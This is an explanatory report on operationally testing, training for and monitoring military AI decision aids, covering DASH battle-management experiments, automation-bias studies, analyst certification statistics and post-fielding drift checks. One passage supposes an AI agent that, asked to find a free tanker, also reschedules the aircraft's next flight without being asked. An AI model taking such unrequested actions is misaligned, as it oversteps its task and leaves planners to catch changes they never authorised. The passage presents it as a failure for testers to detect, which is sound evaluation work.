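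For decoys, testers could report the results at each stage. If the aid marks 30 of 40 decoys as targets, the analysts reject 24 of those marks, and a second sensor exposes five more, one false target reaches the strike list. Reporting only that the aid failed against three-quarters of the decoys would make the unit look helpless, and reporting only the final figure would hide how much depended on the analysts.

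Someone other than an analyst may be the first to see an attack on the network. *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), an older instruction, calls for representative users in operational tests of cybersecurity and says these tests may include network administrators, maintainers and the help desk. If the contractor runs the help desk and closes it at five, it should also close at five during the test.

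### Recording, scoring and reporting

The software should log when each image arrived, when the mark appeared, when the analyst opened the image, and what she decided. If an analyst accepts a mark two seconds after it appears, she has probably not checked it. An eye tracker can help show whether an analyst overlooked a warning or saw it and dismissed it, the question left unresolved about the crew of the Vincennes. The manual provides for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators for purposes like this.

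Testers also have to know which model they are testing. The manual requires test plans to state whether models are trained during the test and how versions change. If engineers improve the aid on Wednesday, testers should report Monday's and Friday's results separately.

Unlike many decisions, plans have no correct answer that testers can look up, so someone has to judge them. At least two judges should score each plan separately, against criteria fixed in advance and without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Machine-written plans are often tidier, so testers may have to put all the plans into the same format to hide their source. The report should state how often the judges agreed, because a five-point difference between two tools means very little if the judges agree on only six plans in ten.

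The final report gives counts for each condition, names the scorers and lists problems with the test itself, such as a day lost to a broken server. It should also list the conditions that testers planned to cover but did not.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Some of the most complete public figures on crews working with AI planning tools come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, companies and a military coding team build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated fight. The sprints are experiments at an early stage of software development. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force uses the results to write requirements for software it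 may buy later.

Most of the published numbers come from the Air Force's press office. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports the numbers for the first sprint, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports those for the third. The figures below for the second sprint come from Major General Robert Claude, who spoke to The War Zone. In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of the functions in a larger event called MASH, which a captain describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026).

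| Experiment | Task | Crews without the tools | With the tools, or the tools alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about a target | Baseline | Decisions seven times as fast, three times as many valid options |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | 16 minutes, 3 options | 8 seconds, 10 options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a course of action | 19 minutes, 48% of options usable | Under a minute, 97% usable for the best tool |
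| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |

The gain in speed is large and consistent enough that it is hard to doubt. In DASH 1, crews worked first without the tools and then with them on similar scenarios, so practice may have helped, but practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times as fast. The captain's comparison in MASH has the same weakness, because the slow result came a week before the fast one.

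The size of the gain is less certain because accounts of DASH 2 differ. By Claude's figures, the software was 120 times as fast as the crews and produced about three times as many options. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports 30 times as many options, and Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that runs the sprints, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times as fast. An airman who took part put the crews' baseline at about ten minutes rather than 16. The speakers may have been describing different tools or parts of the process.

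More options are useful only if the crew can review them. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes per problem, longer than the crews took to choose a weapon themselves. The tools therefore ranked their solutions, and testers should score the top few that a crew would read.

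About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations in DASH 2 were valid, although Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised the figure above 90. At 70 per cent, if errors were independent, a list of the top three would contain at least one bad option about two times in three. In an example Claude gave, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared seeker without taking account of cloud. A crew has to spot such an error quickly. The published results cover the machine's errors and the time saved, but not how often crews chose an option that would have failed (the over-reliance rate).

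The contrast between 97 and 48 per cent in DASH 3 needs the most care, for several reasons that Ohlund himself gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and one hour to solve them. The crews worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, after reading about 20 pages of new material. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and spreadsheets beforehand so that its software could read them. In a war somebody would have to do that work, so a fair test would include it in the tool's time.

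The 97 per cent is also the best result among seven teams, but it is compared with a figure for people in general. Some of the best tool's lead may be luck. If all seven tools had a true rate of 90 per cent and the judges scored 30 options from each, the highest score would average about 97 per cent. Luck of that kind could not explain a gap as wide as the one between the machines and the crews, but it could mislead a buyer choosing between companies. Testing the winner again on new problems would correct for this.

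Another gap is that the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, which caused the failure that Claude described in DASH 2. Staff instead announced events such as a closed airfield manually. The high score is therefore little evidence that the tools had learned to choose weapons suited to cloudy conditions. Ohlund also reported that his team saw no hallucinations (invented or unfounded output), but the tools could still make ordinary mistakes, since 3 per cent of even the best tool's options were not usable.

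Air Force staff did the scoring. Henley reports in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that in a forerunner in September 2024, members of the team that ran the event considered each tool's speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. In DASH 2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected data on operators' performance and workload. In MASH, the operators also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is an excellent way to improve software, and Henley reports that the plans became better and more numerous in the second week. But it is a poor way to judge software, because people who have spent ten days helping to build a tool are no longer typical users of it. None of these accounts mentions judges who did not know which plans came from a machine. A purchase decision would need a separate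 trial, with new crews and scorers from an operational test agency.

MASH also linked tools from different companies, so that one tool's output became the next one's input. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, only 73 per cent of the final plans would be free of error. Testers therefore have to score the whole chain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis of the data was still under way.

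The Air Force planned another sprint for 13 to 23 July 2026, according to a solicitation in FedOps' *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026). In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley writes that the latest event compared baseline runs with runs using the companies' tools, in scenarios where the rules of engagement changed during play. She gives no figures for speed or for usable options.

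### Language models, agents and the gap in the rules

The manual excludes generative AI and also reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. But its examples of what may push a system outside its expected limits include hallucinations, which are mainly a problem of generative systems.

The department may have since updated the manual to cover the excluded types, so testers should check for a newer version before they plan a trial. The standard test methods that the White House ordered for October 2026 might also fill part of the gap.

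Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 still applies, and testers can turn to the department's guidebooks for methods. According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks explain how to do it. Testers can also give a language model the manual's human-machine tasks. For example, a staff officer can try to predict which questions the model will get wrong, just as an analyst predicts the aid's marks.

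Two small Brazilian evaluations show what developers do in the meantime. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) gave ten questions on air force doctrine to four analysts and to a system built on a language model. Three analysts answered all ten correctly and the fourth answered eight. The system also answered eight correctly and took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took between 15 and 42. It did worse than three of the four analysts, though the developers stress its speed and doctrinal grounding. With only ten questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The developers also timed a fast mode, but they consider the slower standard mode essential for checking the system's answers. Staff who had to verify its answers would therefore not get the full time saving.

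In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three models' answers to five questions on tactics, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the models averaged 4.67 on the question about the advantage of flying in pairs, and the third averaged 4.00. Expert ratings are a reasonable early check that a tool's answers make sense. But with three raters, the gap between the models is only two points in total, and no pilot had to act on an answer. Pilots might also give a high mark to a fluent answer with one wrong altitude.

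In an operational test of a language model, testers also have to ask the important questions many times, because the same question can produce different answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 5 per cent of the time, testers who ask it 20 times will miss that answer more than a third of the time. They would have to ask it 59 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. Testers should also reword the questions as hurried officers would, with abbreviations and spelling mistakes.

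Testers can also seed errors in an operational test. For example, they can insert one error in a ten-page intelligence summary, such as listing a destroyed bridge as intact, and see whether the staff find it before they send a convoy. They should vary where the error appears, because readers may skim the later pages. They can also record whether the officer opened the source that the model cited or only asked the model whether it was sure.

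Testers need to check an agent's actions as well as its answer. An agent is a program, often built on a language model, that carries out steps itself, such as searching a database, drafting an order and sending it. Suppose a planner asks one to find a free tanker aircraft. The agent names the right tanker but also reschedules that aircraft's next flight to keep it free. A test that scored only the answer would record a success. The manual does not formally cover this case, but its instruction to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks suits it well. Testers can give the agent a copy of the network, with the same permissions it would have in service, and log every action. They can then count the actions nobody asked for and how many of those the planner noticed in time to reverse.

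The main worry with a drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning in a simulator is that it may depend on some quirk of the simulated world, such as wind that never gusts. Testers can fly the same manoeuvres in the simulator and on a range to see where the results differ. They can then have a typical crew supervise the drone during those manoeuvres, when it will most need someone to take over.

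## Training operators and commanders in proportion to risk

An operational test shows how crews perform after a particular course, so a force also has to decide what that course should teach. A clerk who uses a language model to tidy a memo can learn enough in an hour. An analyst whose marks go to a strike cell needs days of practice and an exam, because an error she lets through can kill someone.

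### Four levels of training

Published rules cover whom to train in more detail than how skilled the trainees must become. Neither the Political Declaration nor the American test rules set a pass mark or a period for which a qualification should last. Only the last row of the table comes from published documents, and the rows above it are proposals.

| | Every user | Operator of a decision-support system | Weapon crew | Commander |
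|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Permitted uses, common faults, how to check an output | Where this system fails, how rare real targets are, which error is worse | What each mode and order does, what the crew can still stop, how a friendly aircraft can look hostile | Thresholds, the harm from each kind of error, how tempo affects checking |
| Practice | Correcting outputs from their own job | Seeded errors, and shifts without the system | Full crew in a simulator, with faults and long quiet periods | Exercises in which marks arrive faster than staff can check them |
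| Test | Ten outputs, five of them wrong | 500 marks, 50 of them wrong | Twelve dangerous encounters | Three missions, with a threshold and a pace to set for each |
| Pass mark | Finds four of the five errors and rejects at most one sound output | Accepts at most nine wrong marks and rejects at most 45 right ones | Never fires at a friend or misses a real threat | Never sets a pace that the staff cannot check |
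| Renewal | Every year | Every six months | Every three months, and when the crew changes | On appointment, then every year |
| Published basis | A 45-minute course for all US Marines | The declaration: the system's limits and automation bias | The same | The same, for those who approve use |

The level of training should depend on the risk grade of the use. An analyst who uses the launcher-finding aid to decide which images to open first may need only the first column and a list of the aid's known faults. She needs the second column before her marks go to the strike cell.

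The renewal intervals are guesses, and a force should adjust them based on its own results. If analysts do as well after six months as they did on the day they qualified, the force can try nine months. A service's existing qualification rules for a weapon would still apply.

The weapon crew's test proves little about rare failures, because 12 encounters without a mistake rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent. The test can show that the crew knows what to do when a friendly helicopter's transponder dies, but it cannot replace a safeguard such as a corridor into which the gun will not fire.

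Commanders need different lessons because they decide how much time everyone else has. Suppose the aid produces 600 marks in a twelve-hour shift, and checking one properly against a second sensor takes two minutes. An analyst who works 50 minutes of each hour can check only 300. The commander can add an analyst, raise the confidence threshold and miss more launchers, or accept that half the marks will arrive too late. If she does none of these, the analyst will probably spend only one minute on each mark, without anyone having decided that this is safe.

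For systems that propose plans, Pfaff wants commanders to decide which tasks to delegate and which judgements to keep, and to check in each decision cycle whether the system's account of the situation has begun to diverge from events. An exercise could test this with a series of reports that gradually contradict the staff's assessment of the enemy's plan. The examiner would record how many reports arrived before someone reconsidered that assessment.

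### Explaining automation bias

The simplest training is a briefing that people tend to rely too much on automation. Skitka (2000) found in *Automation bias and errors* that such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Skitka's fuller report to NASA appears to describe the same experiment, in which 144 students, working alone or in pairs, did the simulated flight task with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

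| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check it | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check it, and why people make omission and commission errors | 2.59 | 43% |

A briefing that explained the errors reduced commission errors by about a third, which is a good result for what seems to have been a short briefing. Ordering people to check, without the explanation, made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen.

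The best-trained group still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six regardless of training. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives the operator a chance to remember the briefing, but nothing reminds her of it when the aid misses an event.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They are right if "prevent" means "eliminate", but training can still be worthwhile for a force that expects it to reduce errors by, say, a third and designs the rest of the system to handle the remaining errors.

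### Teaching where the system fails

An analyst cannot stay careful everywhere for twelve hours. A general warning is therefore less useful to her than knowing that the aid gets 2 in 100 marks wrong in clear air and 18 in 100 wrong in haze.

Some evidence suggests that people use such figures sensibly. In another experiment, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told them how reliable each source was, and varied the figures over 18 decisions. Most students chose the more reliable source, and they showed no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that people weigh contrary evidence well enough when it is put in front of them, and that they make commission errors mainly because they never look at it.

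The students had a written problem and no time limit, so soldiers may do worse. The result still suggests that a lesson on error patterns should also cover where to look for more evidence. An analyst who is told only to be careful in haze still has the same hazy photograph to judge from. She should also learn to ask for the radar image before accepting a mark, because it could change her mind.

In the earlier cockpit experiment, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44). Their belief may have made them more careful, but students who were already careful would also have noticed more of the aid's errors. The correlation is therefore only weak support for teaching operators the aid's error rate.

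### Practising with failures

Instructors can let trainees experience the system's failures instead of describing them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The students could check the diagnosis by opening the tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

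All participants were told that the aid could fail. During training, one group also worked through ten faults, two of which the aid missed. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Share of students who made the error | Warning only | Warning and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
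| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% across both groups, with no real difference | |

People who had practiced with missed alarms did much better the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second miss, the group without that practice had caught up, apparently because it had learned the same lesson from the first. In a war, the first thing the aid misses might be an incoming missile, so it is better for operators to experience a miss in training first.

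The practice did not reduce commission errors. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault still trusted its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely between alarms. Trainees therefore seem to need practice with each kind of failure. For the launcher-finding aid, a course should include lorries that the aid marks as launchers and launchers that it fails to mark.

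Training with false diagnoses from an automated aid reduces commission errors, in which operators follow the aid's wrong advice, but does not eliminate them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey that used false diagnoses in training.

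In a larger experiment on the same simulator, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) gave 88 engineering students an aid that diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Half the students had also seen it make a mistake at the start of the session.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | No earlier mistake | One earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
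| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One bad experience seems to have cut errors by about three-quarters. Nearly all of the difference came from the students who met the final error after half an hour. After two hours the counts were three and two, too small to show whether the protection had worn off. The students with the early bad experience still checked more throughout those two hours, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. These results don't show how much of the effect would remain after four quiet months, so instructors should repeat the practice in service.

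Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped part of the check. The other five had opened every reading that contradicted the aid, but four of them seem not to have taken the readings in. Requiring analysts to open the second sensor's image will therefore not always help. An instructor can ask them afterwards what the image showed, as the researchers did, to find out who opened it without taking it in.

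These experiments used students, often in small numbers, and the share who followed a wrong diagnosis varied widely even on the same simulator. The West Point experiment did not test any particular training, although Horowitz told Defense One that it suggests training against automation bias could work. A service could get much better evidence cheaply by randomly assigning half of each course intake to practise with seeded errors, giving the other half the same hours of ordinary instruction, and testing everyone at the end and again six months later.

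### Feedback and work without the system

In the life-support experiment, students recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so some of the benefit may have come from the feedback. Analysts in service rarely get such feedback, because the strike cell seldom tells them what a vehicle turned out to be.

Feedback should separate wrong marks accepted from right marks rejected, and show where each error happened. Suppose an analyst accepts six of 20 wrong marks and rejects 18 of 180 right ones. She can't learn either of these things from her overall score of 88 per cent. If five of the six accepted errors were in haze and most of the 18 wrongly rejected marks were in clear air, the instructor can tell her to check more in haze and less elsewhere.

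Operators also need to remain able to do the job themselves. Manzey and colleagues compared three aids with increasing levels of automation and found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated one. The effect is not certain, because they also cite an experiment in which people returned to manual work more successfully after using the more automated aid, perhaps because they had spent longer checking it. Pfaff warns that months of relying on AI can erode cognitive skills until they are too hard to regain when a unit needs them.

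A reasonable precaution is to have analysts work one shift in ten without the aid and compare their results with their results at qualification. This practice maintains the skill they need to catch the aid's errors, since an analyst who can no longer tell a launcher from a lorry has no basis for rejecting a mark. The start of a course could follow the example of Reichenbach and colleagues, whose students practised finding faults by hand for about four hours and had to pass a 45-minute test on another day before they saw the aid.

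### Rehearsed rules

Some rules could catch errors that an analyst relying on vigilance alone would miss, provided the crew can still follow those rules when tired and busy.

- Record a judgement first. The analyst writes "launcher", "lorry" or "unsure" before the aid's mark appears. This suits the strike cell, but may be too slow for the base that sends troops to shelter.
- Write down what the check showed. "Radar: no launch rail" takes a few seconds longer than ticking a box. It is aimed at people who look at the contrary evidence without taking it in, though nobody seems to have tested it on them.
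- Confirm the mode before the order. A crew that had to say "automatic" aloud before anyone moved a launcher to ready would have had a chance to prevent the accidental Patriot launch of April 2003.
- Stop at a fixed point. For example, the crew returns to manual search after two proven errors in an hour, or when haze exceeds the tested range. Without a number, people may argue about it for as long as the fault lasts.

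Two-person crews in Skitka's experiment made as many errors as individuals, so asking a second person may not make a decision safer. The co-pilots had up to 75 multiplication problems to work through and watched the same screen as the pilots. Many second reviewers are in a similar position, with their own work to do and the same information the first reviewer had.

A second reviewer should catch more errors if they have separate evidence and don't know the first reviewer's answer. If two reviewers each accept 30 per cent of wrong marks and judge independently, 9 per cent get past both. If the second instead accepts 80 per cent of the wrong marks the first accepted, 24 per cent get past both, so adding the second reviewer catches only six more of every 100 wrong marks.

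Instructors should time analysts applying these rules under load before making the rules compulsory. If the aid delivers a mark every minute and applying the rules to each mark takes 90 seconds, analysts will start to skip steps by the end of the first hour, and each will skip different steps.

### Certifying an analyst

Suppose an analyst sees 20 seeded errors during her exam and accepts two. Her measured over-reliance rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. She may accept almost none of the aid's mistakes or nearly a third of them.

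The table shows how often analysts with different true rates would pass four possible exams.

| Wrong marks in the exam | Most she may accept | True rate 10% | True rate 20% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 68% | 21% | 4% |
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 63% | 24% |
| 50 | 5 | 62% | 5% | under 1% |
| 50 | 9 | 98% | 44% | 4% |

If the exam contains only 20 errors, the force must either fail a third of its good analysts or pass a quarter of its poor ones. The proposed programme therefore uses an exam with 50 errors and passes analysts who accept no more than nine, which results in few mistakes of either kind. If one mark in ten is wrong, this exam has 500 marks and takes a little over four hours at 30 seconds per mark. The examiner can stop early once an analyst has accepted ten errors.

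The exam is still poor at separating analysts near the middle. An analyst with a true rate of 20 per cent passes 44 per cent of the time. If the strike cell's assurance case depends on analysts accepting fewer than 20 per cent of wrong marks, a score of nine in 50 is not enough to show that an individual analyst meets the limit. The force would have to lower the pass mark to five, which would fail more than a third of the analysts whose true rate is 10 per cent.

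It can often avoid that by using the group's results for the assurance case. If ten analysts together accept 60 of 500 wrong marks, the group's rate is 12 per cent, with an interval of about 9 to 15 per cent, or somewhat wider if the analysts differ a lot. That result supports a claim about the unit, so the individual exam only has to keep out people who are clearly unsafe.

Even a few retakes make an exam much easier to pass by luck. An analyst who misses 20 per cent of errors has about one chance in five of passing an exam that contains 20 errors and allows two misses. With three attempts, her chance rises to about one in two, even if she learns nothing. The unit should require more practice before a retake, use new images, and consider the results of all her attempts together.

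A test that limits how many wrong marks an analyst accepts also needs to limit how many right marks the analyst rejects, because otherwise an analyst could pass by rejecting everything. The rate of rejected right marks is easier to measure because right marks are plentiful. If an analyst rejects 18 of 180, the interval for the true rate is about 6 to 15 per cent. For a base that uses the marks to send troops to shelter, the limit on rejected right marks should be the stricter of the two.

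Analysts will probably accept more wrong marks on an ordinary night than in an exam, so the certificate should state the share of errors, the time per mark and the length of the session.

### What armed forces teach in 2025 and 2026

Most of the training that American forces have publicised belongs in the every-user column. Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) reports that every Marine, active or reserve, must complete a basic 45-minute online AI course by 31 December 2026. In interview-style segments, experts discuss policy, practical uses and responsible use. A spokesman said the course aimed to build awareness of the tool, not technical expertise. Intermediate and advanced courses were still in development in May.

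The course covers the models on GenAI.mil, a platform that the Department of Defense launched in December 2025 to give its staff commercial language models on a secure network. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, the department counted more than one million users within two months and said that training for all personnel would continue. The total reached 1.5 million by July. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that weekly figure for September. These figures count the platform's users and do not show how many people took a course or what they could do afterwards.

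Officials also tend to describe training as a way to increase use. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, the Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, said that training was "driving the adoption" and should make hesitant staff comfortable with the technology. This is a sensible way to address under-reliance, but a course that only makes people more comfortable may also lead them to accept more wrong answers. Judged by its number of users, such a course would still appear successful. In the international aircraft experiment, people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice, which gives some reason for concern.

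The risk is limited while staff use the platform for paperwork, as an industry adviser at the same event said they mostly do, but it would grow if the tools moved closer to combat. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the department set up a task force for a 180-day pilot that places technical experts in operational units. The experts are to build AI into live mission work and support battlefield decisions. An expert working beside the staff could be much better than an online course at teaching them where the tool fails, if the pilot allows time for it.

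West Point has gone beyond a single course and made "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield" its academic theme for 2024–25, according to Defense One. The cadets in the experiment scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge as the public. Nobody has published how many hours of instruction they received, so another academy could not easily copy the result.

Proposals for training operators of riskier systems tend to borrow from aviation. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) argue that forces should train and monitor AI operators continuously, as they do aircrew, and teach them about their own habits as well as the machine. For example, people may take more risks when they have a safeguard. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, and an analyst might take less care with her marks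 if she knows a radar operator will check them. Military trainers outside the United States have similar ideas. *Training Trust* (2026), the summary of a talk at the military-training conference ITEC, recommends practice with an AI system's changing behaviour over static explanation, but it gives no trial results.

### Whether training shifts the blame

Critics object that a force that certifies its operators can blame them for design faults. Alberdi (2009), whose work on operator errors grew out of a study of computer-assisted cancer detection, considers it too simplistic to treat training as the natural defence against these errors.

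The experiments support much of this objection. Skitka's best-trained students still followed 43 per cent of wrong instructions. If a force's tests show that qualified analysts accept 12 per cent of wrong marks, an analyst who accepts one has done what the force should have expected of her. Design also changes how often people fail. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

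The design of the Boeing 737 Max reduced pilot training. Christianson and colleagues recount that moving the engines changed how the aircraft flew, which should have required significant new training. Boeing instead wrote non-AI flight-control software to make the aircraft fly like the older model. After faulty sensor readings, the software put two airliners into repeated dives that their pilots could not overcome. Better training might have helped the pilots, but the decision to go without it was made at a much higher level.

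The objection is weaker as an argument against training itself. A unit in the field cannot redesign the aid, but a briefing that removes a third of commission errors may soon save lives. Operators would be blamed for errors even without training, and they would make more of them.

A force can make the certificate harder to misuse by recording on it how much time the analyst had per mark when she qualified. If she qualified at two minutes per mark and her commander gives her 20 seconds, the certificate no longer covers her work, and the commander should have to sign for the extra risk. Accident reports should also record the time available for each decision and the error rate that testers had measured in advance.

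The share of analysts who fail an exam also helps to identify the cause. If one in ten fails, that analyst probably needs more practice or a different job. If nine in ten fail after the same course, the force should examine the course, the display and the workload before the analysts themselves.

Threatening operators with punishment is unlikely to make up for a poor design, since accountability had no significant effect on the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested. An analyst who expects punishment also has a reason to hide that she nearly accepted a wrong mark, which instructors need to know to prepare the next course.

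## Deciding to field the system, monitoring it and testing it again

Testing and training reduce a system's risk but do not remove it. Testers can report that analysts accept 12 per cent of the launcher-finding aid's wrong marks, but an official has to decide whether that rate is low enough for a strike cell to use the aid.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

In American programmes, the rank of the official who accepts a safety risk depends on the size of the risk. Under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E and related acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. The executive who oversees a group of related programmes must accept a serious risk, and the service's senior acquisition official must accept a high one. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons subject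 to senior review also need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding.

The users' agreement matters because acquisition officials work far from the danger. But other people may be in danger too. Before accepting the risk of a ship's automatic gun, an official would be wise to ask both the crew that will operate it and the helicopter squadron that will fly past it.

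### Approving only what testers tried

An approval that names only the product will soon cover uses that nobody tested. For the strike cell, a useful approval might look like this:

| Item | What the official approves |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 3, on the computers used in the test |
| Use | Suggesting possible launchers to the strike cell's analysts |
| Conditions | Desert and forest, in clear air or light haze |
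| Crew | Qualified analysts with at least two minutes for each mark |
| Excluded | Snow, heavy haze and any direct link to a weapon |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

Engineers can build some of these limits into the software, for example by hiding the marks when haze exceeds the tested range. But a commander caught in unexpected snow may prefer a doubtful aid to none, so it seems better to let a named officer override most limits and record the reason. The direct link to a weapon should stay locked, with no override. Testers can also use the override records to see which conditions the unit needs tested next.

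An official who is dissatisfied with an AI aid's test results can still approve it with limits. For example, she can approve it for sorting images but not for choosing targets, or issue it to one unit for three months before the others get it.

### What urgent fielding leaves out

Operational testing normally comes before full-rate production or deployment, but a force under attack might not wait that long. The 2023 directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon when the military need is urgent, but not the legal review. Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems also provides for interim approvals.

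A basic trial with operators takes less than an hour, though forces in a hurry are tempted to drop it because the soldiers it needs are busy elsewhere. If ten analysts each judge 100 of the aid's marks, including ten wrong ones, at 30 seconds a mark, they will finish in 50 minutes. Together they will have judged 100 wrong marks, which is enough to show whether analysts accept roughly a tenth of the aid's errors or nearly half. Frequent errors keep analysts alert, and they may accept more of them when errors are rarer, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

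Some tests take months because they need winter weather or enough engagements to count failures that happen once in 10,000. An interim approval should list each test that the force has postponed, with a date and the name of the person who will run it, and should lapse if the test hasn't been run by that date. Otherwise the interim approval can become permanent when people turn to the next emergency.

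The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared American military test policies with the practice of companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies bring in testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users what they think. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the policies for urgent purchases and for software contained more of this practice than those for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding.

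### Signs that the system or its users have changed

Once a unit has the aid, the incoming images, the aid's performance on them and the analysts' habits can all change. The Department of Defense's AI test manual requires testers to enable timely detection of data drift, which is a change in the inputs. It also calls for testers to support monitoring of fielded systems, with measures such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. It sets no thresholds, so each programme has to choose its own.

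Changes in the images are the easiest to detect because measuring them doesn't require anyone to confirm what the vehicles are. The software can count hazy images, unfamiliar camera angles and damaged frames. If testers have already measured the aid's error rate in haze, they can use a rise in the share of hazy images to predict an increase in errors before anyone has confirmed one.

The number of marks is a poor warning sign, because it may fall only slightly when the share of correct marks falls sharply. In the earlier example, where one vehicle in 200 was a launcher, the aid marked about 246 of 10,000 vehicles, and 19 per cent of those marks were correct. If the enemy withdraws most of its launchers, so that only one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, the aid will still mark about 209 vehicles, but fewer than 5 per cent of the marks will be correct.

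To measure performance directly, someone has to check what a sample of the marked vehicles really were. Suppose testers measured a wrong-mark rate of 5 per cent for a particular use, and the unit investigates 100 randomly chosen marks each week. If it raises an alarm whenever ten or more are wrong, it will get a false alarm about once every 35 weeks. If the true rate doubles to 10 per cent, the unit has a 55 per cent chance of noticing in any one week and a 91 per cent chance of noticing within three. A strike cell may not want to wait three weeks, so it could set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

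The sample must include marks that analysts rejected, because a unit that investigates only the vehicles it attacked will not discover that it has been rejecting real launchers.

Missed launchers are even harder to find. If the aid misses 5 per cent of launchers, and one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, only about one unmarked vehicle in 3,900 will be a launcher, so checking unmarked vehicles at random would waste nearly all the effort. A better method is to start with launchers that the force found in some other way, perhaps because they fired, and check whether the aid marked them in earlier images. That sample is much better than none, although it is biased towards launchers that are active or easy to find.

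### Watching the operators' habits

The software can record how long analysts spend on each mark, how often they ask for a second sensor and how many marks they accept. These figures can show that a habit has changed, but not always whether the change is bad. If analysts used to accept 91 per cent of marks and now accept 97, the aid may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking.

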